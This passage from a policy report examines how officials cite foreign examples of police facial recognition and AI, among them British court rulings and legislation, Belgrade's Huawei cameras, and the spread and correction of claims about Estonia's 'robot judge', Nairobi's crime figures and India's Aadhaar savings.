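The police won a second important case in April 2026, when the High Court upheld the policy that London's Metropolitan Police had adopted in September 2024 (*The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, 2026). The policy sets criteria for watchlists and permits live facial recognition only in crime hotspots, in protective security operations such as major events, and in places where missing people may be or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. The judges decided that these limits fixed the problems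 identified in *Bridges*, and that human rights law does not require a policy to remove all discretion.

This ruling is less useful as a foreign precedent than it seems. It concerned one force's policy, and other forces in England and Wales also use the technology. The claimants, Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, so the judges did not rule on either point. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal. The policy that the judges approved did not yet exist when Chris Tang cited Britain in July 2024.

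On 4 November 2026 the government set out its plans in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). It intends to pass a statute with specific powers and duties, and to create an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office announced the same day that police would be allowed to use live facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people could be in an area, and that independent testers would have to check the software for bias. In extreme cases the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement did not mention approval by a judge or a list of offences.

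The hardest part to settle may be which offences police can use facial recognition for. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect police to use it to pursue someone over an unpaid parking fine. In the Home Office's survey of 3,920 adults, 89% thought live facial recognition acceptable for finding murderers, but only 56% for antisocial behaviour. The British public's support therefore depends on the offence, and an official who cites that support should also say which offences the local system would cover.

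### What regulators and campaigners said

Computer Weekly reported that all the consultation responses published by June agreed that Britain should not continue without a dedicated legal framework. They disagreed about how much to allow. The ICO, the data protection regulator, supported responsible police use in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), but wanted data protection law to remain central. It also asked for more specific legislation, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation*.

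Most campaigners wanted tighter limits. Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread without specific legislation. Statewatch called for a ban on most uses in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, and Privacy International wanted to prohibit live use and any use at protests, among other things. The civil liberties group Liberty asked the government to copy the AI Act's rules on approval, including the 24-hour limit in emergencies. Because Liberty named a specific rule that anyone can look up, its foreign example is easier to assess than "a lot of other jurisdictions".

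William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras in England and Wales, welcomed the November plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but thought it lacked detail. He asked how officials would judge whether a use was necessary and proportionate, which rules would go into the statute and which into a code of practice, and whether the new body would have enough resources. The government plans to legislate through its Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Until Parliament passes the bill, a foreign official who cites "the British framework" has to say whether that means the current patchwork of rules or the planned legislation.

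### Scotland's different course

Police in Scotland do not use live facial recognition, and Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, wants a law in place before they start. In May 2026 he wrote to Scottish ministers that England and Wales had "put the cart before the horse", because the government there paid for the technology before proposing legislation. He did not oppose the technology, which he thought could help with organised crime, terrorism and violence against women, and he thought Scottish police would inevitably want it.

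Neil Gray, the Scottish justice secretary, replied that it was too early to commit to a statute because Scottish police were at least two years from a workable business case, Computer Weekly reported. He promised to study whether any law drafted for England and Wales would suit Scotland. Another option is to use Scotland's existing statutory code of practice on biometrics. Plastow thought this would carry less democratic legitimacy, though Gray noted that the Scottish Parliament could still scrutinise changes to the code.

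The Scottish approach is much closer to Rose's lesson-drawing than most of the Hong Kong examples. Scottish officials looked at a neighbour's experience, saw that it had done things in the wrong order, and planned to assess its law before borrowing it. They were also under less pressure, because their police had not yet bought anything. Scotland's caution is a further reason not to treat "the UK" as one precedent.

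### Law on paper and law in operation

Even a precise comparison of statutes shows only what officials should do. Shaun Thompson, a community worker and one of the claimants in the April 2026 case, was stopped near London Bridge in February 2024 after the system matched him to an image of his brother. A human officer was supposed to catch such errors, but officers questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. The stop predated the policy the judges upheld, so it doesn't show how well the newer rules work, but it does show that a human check can fail in practice.

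Practice also varies between forces that follow the same law. Webster said he had seen differences in recent deployments, and *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the data protection regulator urged police to improve how they govern the data. Purposes can also widen. *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Home Office was defending live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which can target people not suspected of any crime. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistakes in official records could lead the system to flag people wrongly. A country that copied British cameras for finding violent offenders might see the same change of purpose, or its law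 might prevent it.

The EU's ban on live use took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since that August. A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement action over the practices the AI Act bans, and that responsibility for enforcement was scattered among many bodies. The lack of announced action could mean that police are obeying the ban, or that nobody is checking. Anyone who cites the AI Act as proof that European police are under control needs evidence that they are obeying it.

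Detroit already had a face recognition policy when its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking in 2023. A face search had led to a photo line-up in which the victim picked her out, and prosecutors dropped the case about a month later. The 2019 policy limited searches to serious crimes such as carjacking, but it did not stop officers from treating a line-up built on a face match as if it were independent evidence, a gap that the 2024 settlement addressed.

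### Can different rules protect people equally well?

Two countries' safeguards can differ as long as they protect people equally well. No two countries have identical laws, so requiring identical safeguards would rule out ever borrowing another country's system. EU law applies a similar test to personal data sent abroad. Since a 2015 ruling by the EU's top court, the receiving country has had to offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though it may use different means.

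The British cases give this reply some support. The judges in Bridges accepted that local policies could take the place of national rules, and the judges in 2026 found that one force's policy did so. Britain may protect people better than the AI Act on some points. The Metropolitan Police's system immediately deletes the facial data of everyone who doesn't match, while the Act requires deletion when an authority refuses approval and otherwise leaves the matter to data protection law.

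But policymakers have to show that safeguards are equivalent for each risk. A police superintendent and a judge can both refuse a deployment, but the superintendent works for the organisation that wants the arrests. A country without judicial approval might make up for this with an outside body that inspects records soon after each use and can quickly stop a force from using the system. The planned British watchdog might do this, but the government has described the watchdog's power to seek an injunction as a step for extreme cases. Later remedies are also a poor substitute for some protections, because a court can compensate someone for a wrongful stop only after it has happened.

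Policymakers can also use this argument to collect the loosest rule from each place. An official could cite Britain for using the technology without a list of offences, the EU for letting police identify an unknown suspect without a judge, and Detroit for searching without a statute. Each citation would be accurate, but the combination would be looser than any of the three systems, because Britain requires police forces to check for bias, the EU bans untargeted searches, and Detroit bans live use.

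To support a claim of equivalence, policymakers would need to list the origin country's safeguards and name the domestic rule that serves the same purpose as each. Such a list would raise questions about Hong Kong's comparison with London. An inspector can reportedly approve any use in Hong Kong, but only urgent ones in England. Hong Kong's police may keep personal data for up to six months, whereas London's system deletes unmatched faces immediately. The two retention rules may cover different kinds of data, and Hong Kong may have other controls that make up for the lower rank required for approval. Hong Kong's officials are best placed to explain these differences, and they would need to do so before citing London's safeguards to reassure people at home.

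## Does the adopting country have the capacity that made the system work or kept it in check?

A country could copy every British rule on facial recognition and still lack the people who apply them. British police rely on large stores of photographs and on officers who check alerts, while their critics rely on regulators, a national laboratory and courts. An official who cites London's arrests can easily overlook all of these because they existed before the cameras.

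### Six things to look for

"State capacity" is hard to judge from outside. For police facial recognition, most of it comes down to six things that people can observe.

| Part of capacity | What it does | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Image database | Supplies the faces that police search for | How many images it holds, how clear they are and whose they are |
| Trained operators | Turn correct alerts into arrests and reject wrong ones | Training records and the share of alerts that officers reject |
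| Testing laboratory | Measures errors at each match threshold | A published test of the software version in use |
| Buyers who can question vendors | Obtain test data, system logs and a way out of the contract | The terms of the contract |
| Regulator | Investigates and stops unlawful use | Staff, budget, powers and who appoints its head |
| Courts | Decide complaints and order remedies | The time from complaint to judgment |

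Arrests depend mostly on databases and operators. Irish police, for example, have nothing on the scale of the UK's Police National Database. A larger database also does more harm if nobody controls it, because longer watchlists produce more false positives.

Regulators and courts do the most to limit the harm. The Dutch justice inspectorate, for example, reported in 2026 that two formulas in the probation service's software had been swapped since 2018. Courts are slow even in rich countries. Robert Williams waited about four years after his wrongful arrest in Detroit for a settlement, and Shaun Thompson waited more than two for a judgment in London. If courts in the adopting country take ten years, the same law protects people much less there.

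Laboratories and well-informed buyers help make a system work and keep it in check. A good test helps police choose a threshold that finds more wanted people, and it shows which groups the software misidentifies. A buyer who can't demand such tests has to trust the vendor's claims, such as Huawei's figures for falling crime in cities that bought its cameras.

Governments can buy the parts of a system that produce arrests more easily than the parts that keep it in check, because companies sell the former. *Power, Control and the Promise of Technology* (Amuron and Ngamita, 2025), a report for the German development agency GIZ, describes how Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and ZTE often bundle equipment and software with finance and long service contracts. Governments can't buy an independent regulator from a company, and they would have to both fund the regulator and obey it. Testing is a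 partial exception, since a small country could pay a foreign laboratory to test software on local recordings.

Even a well-run service can lack oversight. Azerbaijan's digital identity system links mobile IDs to tax, health and business services. Amuron and Ngamita call it a regional benchmark that has reduced opportunities for corruption, but they also say it operates with limited oversight. A visiting minister could see that the system works well without learning who handles complaints.

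### Belgrade's cameras

Serbia's Interior Ministry began talking to Huawei about a "Safe Society" project in 2011 and signed a strategic partnership with the company in 2017. In early 2019 the minister, Nebojša Stefanović, and the police director, Vladimir Rebić, announced 1,000 cameras at 800 sites in Belgrade, with software to recognise faces and number plates. By July Stefanović was promising 2,000 cameras.

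This timeline comes from the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Analiza Procene uticaja obrade na zaštitu podataka o ličnosti* (2019), which the centre wrote with the digital rights group SHARE Foundation and Partners Serbia. When campaigners asked for the procurement documents, the ministry said they were confidential. They also asked for the crime analysis that Rebić had mentioned on television, and the ministry replied that no document contained it. Either nobody had written the analysis down or the ministry did not want to release it.

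Huawei disclosed more. A case study on its website described a test of nine cameras that could recognise faces and analyse behaviour, followed by 100 cameras at more than 60 sites. The page disappeared soon after SHARE publicised it.

Serbia's new data protection law took effect in August 2019. According to about:intel, a discussion site on surveillance, it does not specifically regulate biometric data or video surveillance. But it does require a data protection impact assessment and the data protection commissioner's opinion before a system like this starts. The ministry had already installed 106 cameras when it sent its assessment to the commissioner on 23 September.

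In the assessment, the ministry wrote that it was following the example of many countries that use intelligent video surveillance. It also said, without giving a source, that British criminologists think cameras can do a lot to prevent crime. Fifteen pages later, it conceded that the few existing studies disagree and are not comparable. It cited countries that rely heavily on cameras but left out the growing number of places that were restricting them. San Francisco and Somerville, Massachusetts, had banned official use of facial recognition only months earlier. The ministry also gave no Serbian crime figures to show why Belgrade needed the system.

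The only risk the ministry identified came from the people who operate the system. It argued that police filming in public could not violate anyone's rights because it was a legitimate police activity. South Wales Police had made a similar assumption before they lost in the Court of Appeal. The most detailed part of the Serbian assessment covered technical security, including an isolated network and logs of who used it. Huawei was also developing encryption to stop anyone from altering the results. The ministry could order safeguards like these from its supplier.

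The three organisations concluded that the assessment did not meet the law's minimum requirements and that the ministry should suspend the project. SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade* reports that the commissioner, Milan Marinović, also found that the assessment did not comply with the law. The ministry rewrote it twice without satisfying him, according to CEPA's *A Disturbing Marriage*. IAPP's *Serbian government's facial recognition rollout draws privacy backlash* reports that Marinović wrote in a separate report that use of the cameras had no legal basis. He later called the decision to deploy them "obviously a political" one, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition vendor Huawei digs deeper into strategic Serbia*.

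A breach of the law's data protection principles carries a maximum fine of two million dinars, about €17,000, which is small beside the cost of a city-wide camera network. Gomez (2021) reported in *Should citizens in Belgrade be concerned by newly installed surveillance cameras?* that Belgrade had about 1,200 smart cameras by July 2021. Even so, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Biometrics in Belgrade* reported that the cameras appeared to be doing mainly ordinary surveillance that year, and that the commissioner's opinion and public pressure seemed to have stalled the biometric functions. It also warned that the authorities could simply switch these functions on.

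The government then tried to change the law. In ANSA's *Serbia:NGO, concerns for law leading to 'total surveillance'* (2021), a French member of the European Parliament warned that a draft police law of September 2021 might give the government a legal basis for biometric mass surveillance. The government withdrew the draft after public criticism and produced another in late 2022, which Bojan Elek of the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy described as a reworking of the first. Serbia's police association welcomed the new draft and pointed out that the EU had long debated facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act*. By then, however, 177 members of the European Parliament were asking for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public places. The government withdrew the second draft too.

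It is unclear whether Serbian police now use live facial recognition. Amuron and Ngamita write that the authorities have used it, through more than 8,000 Chinese-made cameras, to identify people at the protests that began in November 2024. They cite no source, and they say that Serbian law prohibits biometric surveillance in public. In *Social Controls*, Bjelos, a researcher at the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, reports that police have acquired Swedish face recognition software called Griffeye. Griffeye is software for searching images, so police may own it without running it on street cameras.

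Serbia is also preparing its first AI law. In August 2026 a state secretary, Marija Gnjatović, said the law would require accuracy records for high-risk systems and create a regulator and a public register, according to *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji biće usvojen do decembra ove godine* (2026). Serbia must pass it by the end of the year to receive money from an EU fund for the Western Balkans. In October it was still a working draft. Ana Toskić Cvetinović of Partners Serbia said in Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* that the draft nearly copies the EU's AI Act but leaves out the safeguards that matter most in a country with weak independent institutions. The government would appoint the head of the new AI agency and approve its budget, and the draft omits the Act's role for civil society and academics. The EU's money gives Serbia a stronger reason to pass a law on time than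 to create a regulator that could refuse the Interior Ministry.

### Who buys surveillance AI

Serbia is one of many buyers. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, built the largest collection of such purchases so far. They started with the bibliography behind Feldstein's index, in which only 313 of 1,300 items referred to an actual deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies he named, and of others from a list of 2,878 surveillance AI firms in a financial database. Software extracted the details and research assistants checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. Chinese firms made 250 of the sales and American firms 215.

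The best-known finding, that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, is true only relative to their other imports. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18.2 surveillance AI deals each and the other countries 8.5. Because poorer countries buy less advanced technology of most kinds, the researchers compared these deals with trade in products such as robots. After adjusting for national income and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy other advanced technology from a given country, but only half a point less likely to buy surveillance AI.

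Autocracies and weak democracies averaged more deals with Chinese firms than mature democracies did (2.2 against 1.6), but fewer with American firms (0.8 against 2.4).

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of political unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. The researchers found no such pattern in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. Some of the buyers that an official cites as evidence that cameras cut crime may therefore have wanted help with protests.

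The data record deals, which companies often announced themselves, but not whether the cameras worked, whom police searched for or whether crime fell after the sale. They also don't measure how many staff regulators have or how quickly courts work. The study divides countries by a general score for political institutions, which is a crude stand-in for the six parts of capacity.

Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the purchases caused the decline, because a government tightening its control may buy the technology and weaken elections at the same time. Purchases from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline.

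They also report that one of the 21 countries that imported more of the technology during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If those six changes were distributed at random among the 44 countries, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would occur about one time in nine. Mature democracies that bought the technology showed no consistent decline in their elections. This is consistent with existing institutions limiting the harm, but does not prove that they do.

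### What weak oversight looks like

Amuron and Ngamita describe how Zambia bought a "Safe City" camera network from ZTE for more than $200 million, without competitive bidding. In 2024 the country's auditor-general reported that ZTE technicians still controlled key parts of the system. Zambia therefore had an auditor who could find and publicize the problem, but not enough trained engineers to run the system without the vendor. Nobody has confirmed any direct misuse.

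Police in Kazakhstan reportedly arrested a political blogger after a false face match. After the same kind of mistake in Detroit, Robert Williams could at least sue. A data breach in Kazakhstan in mid-2025 exposed the personal data of millions of people, so a large, poorly secured database can also harm people the police never search for.

Regulators are often the weakest part of an adopting country's capacity. The report describes oversight bodies in Moldova as under-resourced and enforcement of Kenya's data protection laws as weak. But its examples mostly illustrate risks, and it does not compare them with similar countries where things went well, so it does not show how often these failures happen.

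### Can a country build the capacity after it buys the system?

Supporters of early adoption can reply that Britain did not have all of this when it began either. South Wales Police started five years before the National Physical Laboratory's tests on volunteers and nine years before the High Court approved London's policy. If British police had waited, perhaps nobody would have discovered which rules they needed. A poorer country that waits until its institutions match Britain's may wait for decades.

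Belgrade gives this argument some support. SHARE Foundation's *Komentari na Nacrt Procene uticaja radnji obrade podataka o ličnosti* (2022) acknowledged that the ministry had put significant resources into a new impact assessment, held a series of open talks with the campaigners and accepted many of their proposed safeguards. The ministry now planned to use biometric surveillance only in very restricted situations. It also rated indiscriminate facial recognition as an unacceptable risk, a big change from 2019.

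But the ministry then lowered that rating to "significant" after counting its technical and organisational safeguards, and SHARE objected that safeguards cannot make an unacceptable risk acceptable. The ministry also wanted to compare faces with images in "existing" records but did not name the records. SHARE thought the ministry still had not shown that the system was necessary, and wanted police to get a court order for each use. SHARE also borrowed from abroad, but it was borrowing checks on the system, and it took some of its questions for the ministry from British regulators' templates.

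Ghana is another encouraging case. Its Data Protection Commission, which dates from 2012, has improved how it handles complaints while the government has been installing thousands of cameras. But the commission had help from the EU and the Council of Europe, and nothing suggests that installing the cameras strengthened it.

In both Britain and Serbia, people outside the police forced the improvements. Edward Bridges could go to court, and SHARE could rely on a commissioner willing to reject the ministry's assessment. Both checks existed before the police had to change their plans. In a country without such checks, officers may get better at finding people as they gain experience with a system, while no one becomes more able to stop the officers.

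Regulating late also leaves fewer options, because long contracts and proprietary software make a system expensive to change or remove. People may change their behaviour before any rules exist. Some protesters in Belgrade had second thoughts about demonstrating when the cameras appeared, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s facial recognition technology causes anxiety in Serbia*, even though the biometric functions may not have been running.

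The case for learning by doing is much stronger if the government can still stop using the system. Amuron and Ngamita suggest asking whether a project has a "sunset clause", which requires the government to authorise the system again after a set date or switch it off. A minister who promises to build capacity along the way could accept such a date and name what must exist by then, such as a published local test and a regulator whose budget the police ministry does not control.

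## Is the foreign example true as told, and who supplied it?

Checking a foreign system's laws, results and institutions is pointless if the system never existed or never did what people say it did. Officials, scholars and journalists have repeated claims about a robot judge in Estonia, a steep fall in crime in Nairobi and annual savings of $11 billion in India. Each claim became more definite as it spread, and its origin can be traced.

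### Estonia's robot judge

On 25 March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia was building an AI judge for small claims. According to Legal Cheek's summary of the article, *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, justice officials had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design it. The system would analyse the documents in disputes worth less than €7,000 and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge.

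Other writers soon repeated the story with fewer qualifications. Four days later, Bournemouth University's *Can AI be a fair judge in court?* (2019) described the project as possibly the first attempt to let an algorithm decide legal cases. Tangermann wrote in *Estonia is Building a “Robot Judge” to Help Clear Legal Backlog* that the ministry was "officially designing" the judge. *Human/AI Teaming*, in the Columbia Law Review, opens by presenting the Estonian project as fact. MaltaToday's *I, Your Honour* compared the project with Malta's Small Claims Tribunal and described Malta as some years behind Estonia but apparently heading the same way.

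On 16 February 2022, almost three years after the Wired article, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called it misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*. The ministry wrote that the Estonian public sector had never had an AI judge project "or even an ambition" for one. It did plan to automate the order for payment procedure, a simple process with a few defined steps that creditors use to claim money. One department of one courthouse runs the procedure and handles about half of all civil cases. The ministry was also using machine learning to transcribe hearings and to remove names from published decisions, and it did not rule out AI that would help judges in future.

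Later accounts support the ministry's denial, though it had its own reasons to deny an embarrassing story, and an official may well have described some plan to Wired that sounded like a robot judge. Amnesty International's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Systems* (2025) reported that Estonian courts use two AI tools, neither of which makes judicial decisions. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes a semi-automated procedure for small claims that issues computer-generated orders. A minister with a backlog of claims over unpaid bills could learn from that procedure, but it doesn't weigh two sides of a dispute.

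The story continued to circulate after the Estonian ministry denied the project in February 2022. That October, *AI is creeping into our courts. Should we be concerned?* (2022), a University of New South Wales text published in Technology Decisions, said the ministry planned to clear its backlog with 100 "AI judges". *AI is creeping into courts. How will Australia respond?*, a version of the same text in Lawyers Weekly, said the ministry was "announcing" this, and so presented the ministry as the source of a plan it had denied.

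*Judiciary*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, warned that Pakistan risked falling behind in digital government and listed seven countries that were using or planning to use AI in their courts. The first was Estonia, with a "fully automated" robot judge. The article also attributed a chatbot called Amica to Canada, but the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria’s Courts and Tribunals* describes Amica as an Australian platform that helps separating couples divide their property. At least one of the seven examples is wrong, and a second probably is too.

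Some writers found the denial and misread it. The commission, an official adviser to an Australian state government, included both the 2019 report and the ministry's reply in its October 2024 paper, but presented them as an example of automated judging that had been "too contentious to implement". This implies that Estonia had a plan and gave it up. *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (2025) goes further and treats Estonia's "rejection" of a proposed robot judge as evidence of sound ethical controls. Opponents of AI in courts could now cite Estonia as the country that considered robot judges and refused them, which would be as wrong as the enthusiasts' account.

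*Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) reports the matter correctly, attributing the story to misleading news reports.

### The fall in crime in Nairobi

In 2014 Huawei and the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom installed a "Safe City" system in Nairobi and Mombasa. In Nairobi it had 1,800 high-definition cameras and a command centre serving 195 police stations, according to *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American group.

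By July 2016, TechArena (2016) had reported on a Huawei event in Kenya, writing that crime had fallen by 46% in the areas the system covered and crediting the figure to an annual report by the Kenyan police. That November, China Daily (2016) wrote that the first phase had "coincided with" a 46% drop in crime between 2014 and 2015. This wording was more careful about the cause but omitted that the figure applied only to covered areas. Huawei repeated the figure in a release announcing a summit for African officials and businesses, which wallstreet:online carried as *Huawei Hosts Safe City Summit in Africa*. The trade publication SecuritySA reported it alongside a keynote speech by an official of UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities. An article from the Africa-China Reporting Project applies the 46% drop to Nairobi as a whole.

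In 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, compared Huawei's claim with the police's own statistics. CSIS's *Watching Huawei’s “Safe Cities”* describes the police figures without printing the counts:

| | Huawei's claim | Kenyan police statistics, according to CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi, 2015 | 46% fall in covered areas of both cities | A smaller fall |
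| Mombasa, 2015 | 46% fall in covered areas of both cities | A slight rise |
| Nairobi, 2017 | No figure | More reported crime than before the cameras |

The Africa-China Reporting Project cites a count by Kenya's statistics bureau of 7,434 reported crimes in Nairobi in 2017. Phionah Uhuru gives a later count of 6,686, up 14.4% from the year before. She dates it to 2021, though a news story she cites appears to place it in 2022. Either way, reported crime in Nairobi has both risen and fallen since the cameras went up.

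Huawei's figure concerned only the areas its system covered and the police figures concern whole cities, so both could be right if crime fell sharply on the streets with cameras and rose or barely changed elsewhere. Reported crime is also a poor measure when a system makes crime easier to report. Huawei says in *Kenyan Safe City Can Now Sleep Better* that the share of emergency calls that connected rose from 30% to 85%. If so, the later rise in reported crime might partly reflect more victims getting through.

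But by the same reasoning, the 46% can't be taken as the effect of the cameras without a comparison with similar streets that had none. It is also more than three times the 13% average in the CCTV review by Piza and colleagues, which is a reason to ask for better evidence than a vendor's summary. The Nairobi claim is best described as unsupported, but nobody has shown that it is false for the covered areas.

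Press reports of the correction were not entirely accurate either. BloombergQuint's *Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype* contrasted the 230 cities in 90 countries that Huawei advertised with the 73 "locales" in 52 countries that CSIS could verify. CSIS had counted agreements, not cities, and explained that one agreement could cover several cities or a whole country. The gap may still be large, but its size can't be found by comparing 230 with 73.

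Kenya kept expanding its relationship with the supplier, Huawei. The Africa-China Reporting Project reports that Kenya's draft budget statement for 2019 proposed extending the system to Kisumu, Nakuru and Eldoret. Domino Theory reports that President William Ruto signed a memorandum with Huawei in 2023. The government may have had other reasons for both decisions, such as terrorist attacks and the cost of changing suppliers.

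### Aadhaar and the $11 billion

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016: Digital Dividends* discussed how India had used digital identity to reduce leakage, meaning subsidy money that never reaches the people it is for. The Bank put the saving on cooking gas at more than $1 billion a year and said that applying the same method to other programmes could save more than $11 billion a year.

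In February 2018 the economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera, writing in India's Economic Times, traced the larger figure to the paper the Bank had cited. According to them, that paper gave about $11.3 billion as the total value of payments under several large welfare programmes, not as an estimate of savings.

Aadhaar may still save money despite Drèze and Khera's objection, since removing duplicate or invented recipients from a list cuts spending. But accounts can mislead here too, because a ration that the system wrongly refuses to an entitled person also looks like a saving.

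Arun Jaitley, India's finance minister, cited the World Bank's estimate in January 2019, almost a year after the objection. He kept it conditional, writing that India could save 77,000 crore rupees (about $11 billion) a year.

When the British government announced its digital identity scheme in September 2025, it claimed in its press release, among other foreign benefits, that India had saved around $10 billion a year by reducing fraud and leakage in welfare. By then the saving was being presented as an accomplished fact. The British figure is close to the World Bank's but not identical, so it may have come from elsewhere, such as the Indian government's own estimates. The scheme's main declared purpose was to stop illegal working, and savings on Indian food and fuel subsidies would have little bearing on that even if the figure were exact.

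### Who supplies the examples

Vendors supply many of these examples. They present existing buyers, known as reference customers, to possible new ones, as Huawei did with Kenya. Huawei also gave a presentation about an unnamed "XX Safe City", where citizens' satisfaction had supposedly risen from 60.2% to 98.3% and emergency response times had more than halved. CSIS could not check these claims because Huawei gave no place, date or source. A named customer is much more useful, since an official can phone the police force and ask what went wrong. But vendors choose which customers to present, and a force that has defended an expensive purchase at home has little reason to criticise it to foreign officials.

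City rankings can have sponsors with an interest in the result. NEC, London's facial recognition supplier, sponsored the Economist Intelligence Unit's Safe Cities Index, which ranked 60 cities in its 2021 edition. Sponsorship alone doesn't show bias, and many of the indicators covered matters such as health care and infrastructure, in which NEC had no obvious stake. But the index has also given cities credit for using data-driven techniques against crime, so a minister who cited it to show that safe cities use such technology would be making a partly circular argument.

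Consultancies, like shared suppliers, can make one firm's design look like agreement between several governments. They can also change the question, as El Salvador's Chilean pension adviser did. But governments hire consultants because they know details that a ministry with few specialists could not find alone. An official relying on a consultancy should find out which other clients bought the same design and whether the firm earns more if the government goes ahead.

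Officials on study visits can ask their own questions, but their hosts decide what they see. According to EPIC, a delegation of South African parliamentarians toured Shanghai's Public Security Bureaus in 2018 to learn about digital policing. Visitors on such a tour would, unless they insisted, be unlikely to meet a defence lawyer or someone the police had stopped by mistake.

Indexes of AI readiness or adoption supply a different kind of example, in which a country's rank is used as an argument. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, for example, combines measures of activity, including research papers, patents, private investment, notable AI models and skilled workers, and users can change the weight of each. India ranked third in the edition published in late 2025, behind the United States and China.

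At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, objected when the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) placed India in a second group of AI powers, saying that Stanford ranked India third in the world for AI preparedness. Stanford did rank India third, but for AI "vibrancy", which is different from preparedness. A large country can publish many papers and train many engineers while most of its offices, courts and police stations remain unready to use AI. India ranks far lower on the IMF's own preparedness index, which scores digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Vaishnaw was defending his country's reputation rather than a particular system, so his mistake did little harm. But a minister elsewhere who cited the same ranking to justify copying an Indian system would have no evidence about whether that system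 works.

### Why the corrections lag behind

Each of the three claims lost a qualification as people repeated it. A reported plan for an AI judge became an actual AI judge, crime in covered areas became crime in Nairobi, and money India could save became money it had saved. The corrections came years later. Estonia's ministry took almost three years to respond, and Drèze and Khera wrote two years after the World Bank. CSIS's comparison appeared more than three years after the Nairobi figure, when Kenya had been running its cameras for five years.

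Checking took only a question to a ministry, a look at a published police report, and a reading of the paper behind a citation. Most writers had little reason to check, because the foreign example was a passing illustration in an argument about something else. Dawn's article, for example, was about Pakistan's courts, and an error about Estonia did not affect its main point.

The corrections seem to have spread fairly well among specialists. EPIC, Domino Theory and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, all cite the police statistics alongside Huawei's 46%. The Estonian denial reached Amnesty International and several legal scholars. The remaining errors are mostly in general articles and lists of countries. This pattern comes from a small set of easily found texts, so it can't show what share of readers saw a correction.

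Research on medical papers gives firmer evidence that citation can make a claim seem authoritative. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped 675 citations among 242 papers on a disputed claim about a protein in diseased muscle. He found that researchers tended to ignore studies that weakened the claim, and that some hypotheses came to be accepted as facts simply because later papers cited them as facts. Policy examples probably spread in a similar way but with less checking, since journal articles go through peer review.

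A correction is also harder to reuse than a claim. A writer who wants to show that courts around the world are adopting AI can add Estonia to a list in half a sentence. Writers who know that Estonia has no robot judge leave it out, so their readers don't learn that the claim is false.

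## What happened when Ireland cited other police forces?

Unlike the stories about Estonia's robot judge and India's savings, the foreign example in Ireland's debate was true. On 25 May 2022 Helen McEntee, then the justice minister, told a conference of police officers that she intended to legislate for facial recognition. She noted that law enforcement partners in the UK and the USA already used it, as did Europol and Interpol, which help national police forces share information. *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill* (McLaughlin, 2025), a July 2025 briefing from Ireland's parliamentary library, summarises her speech.

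McEntee's list showed that the technology existed and that Ireland's partners accepted it, but not that the technology worked. Europol and Interpol are also poor models for a national police force because they don't patrol streets or make arrests. McEntee's own example was modest, a case in which officers have a photo of a person and want to search CCTV recordings for them.

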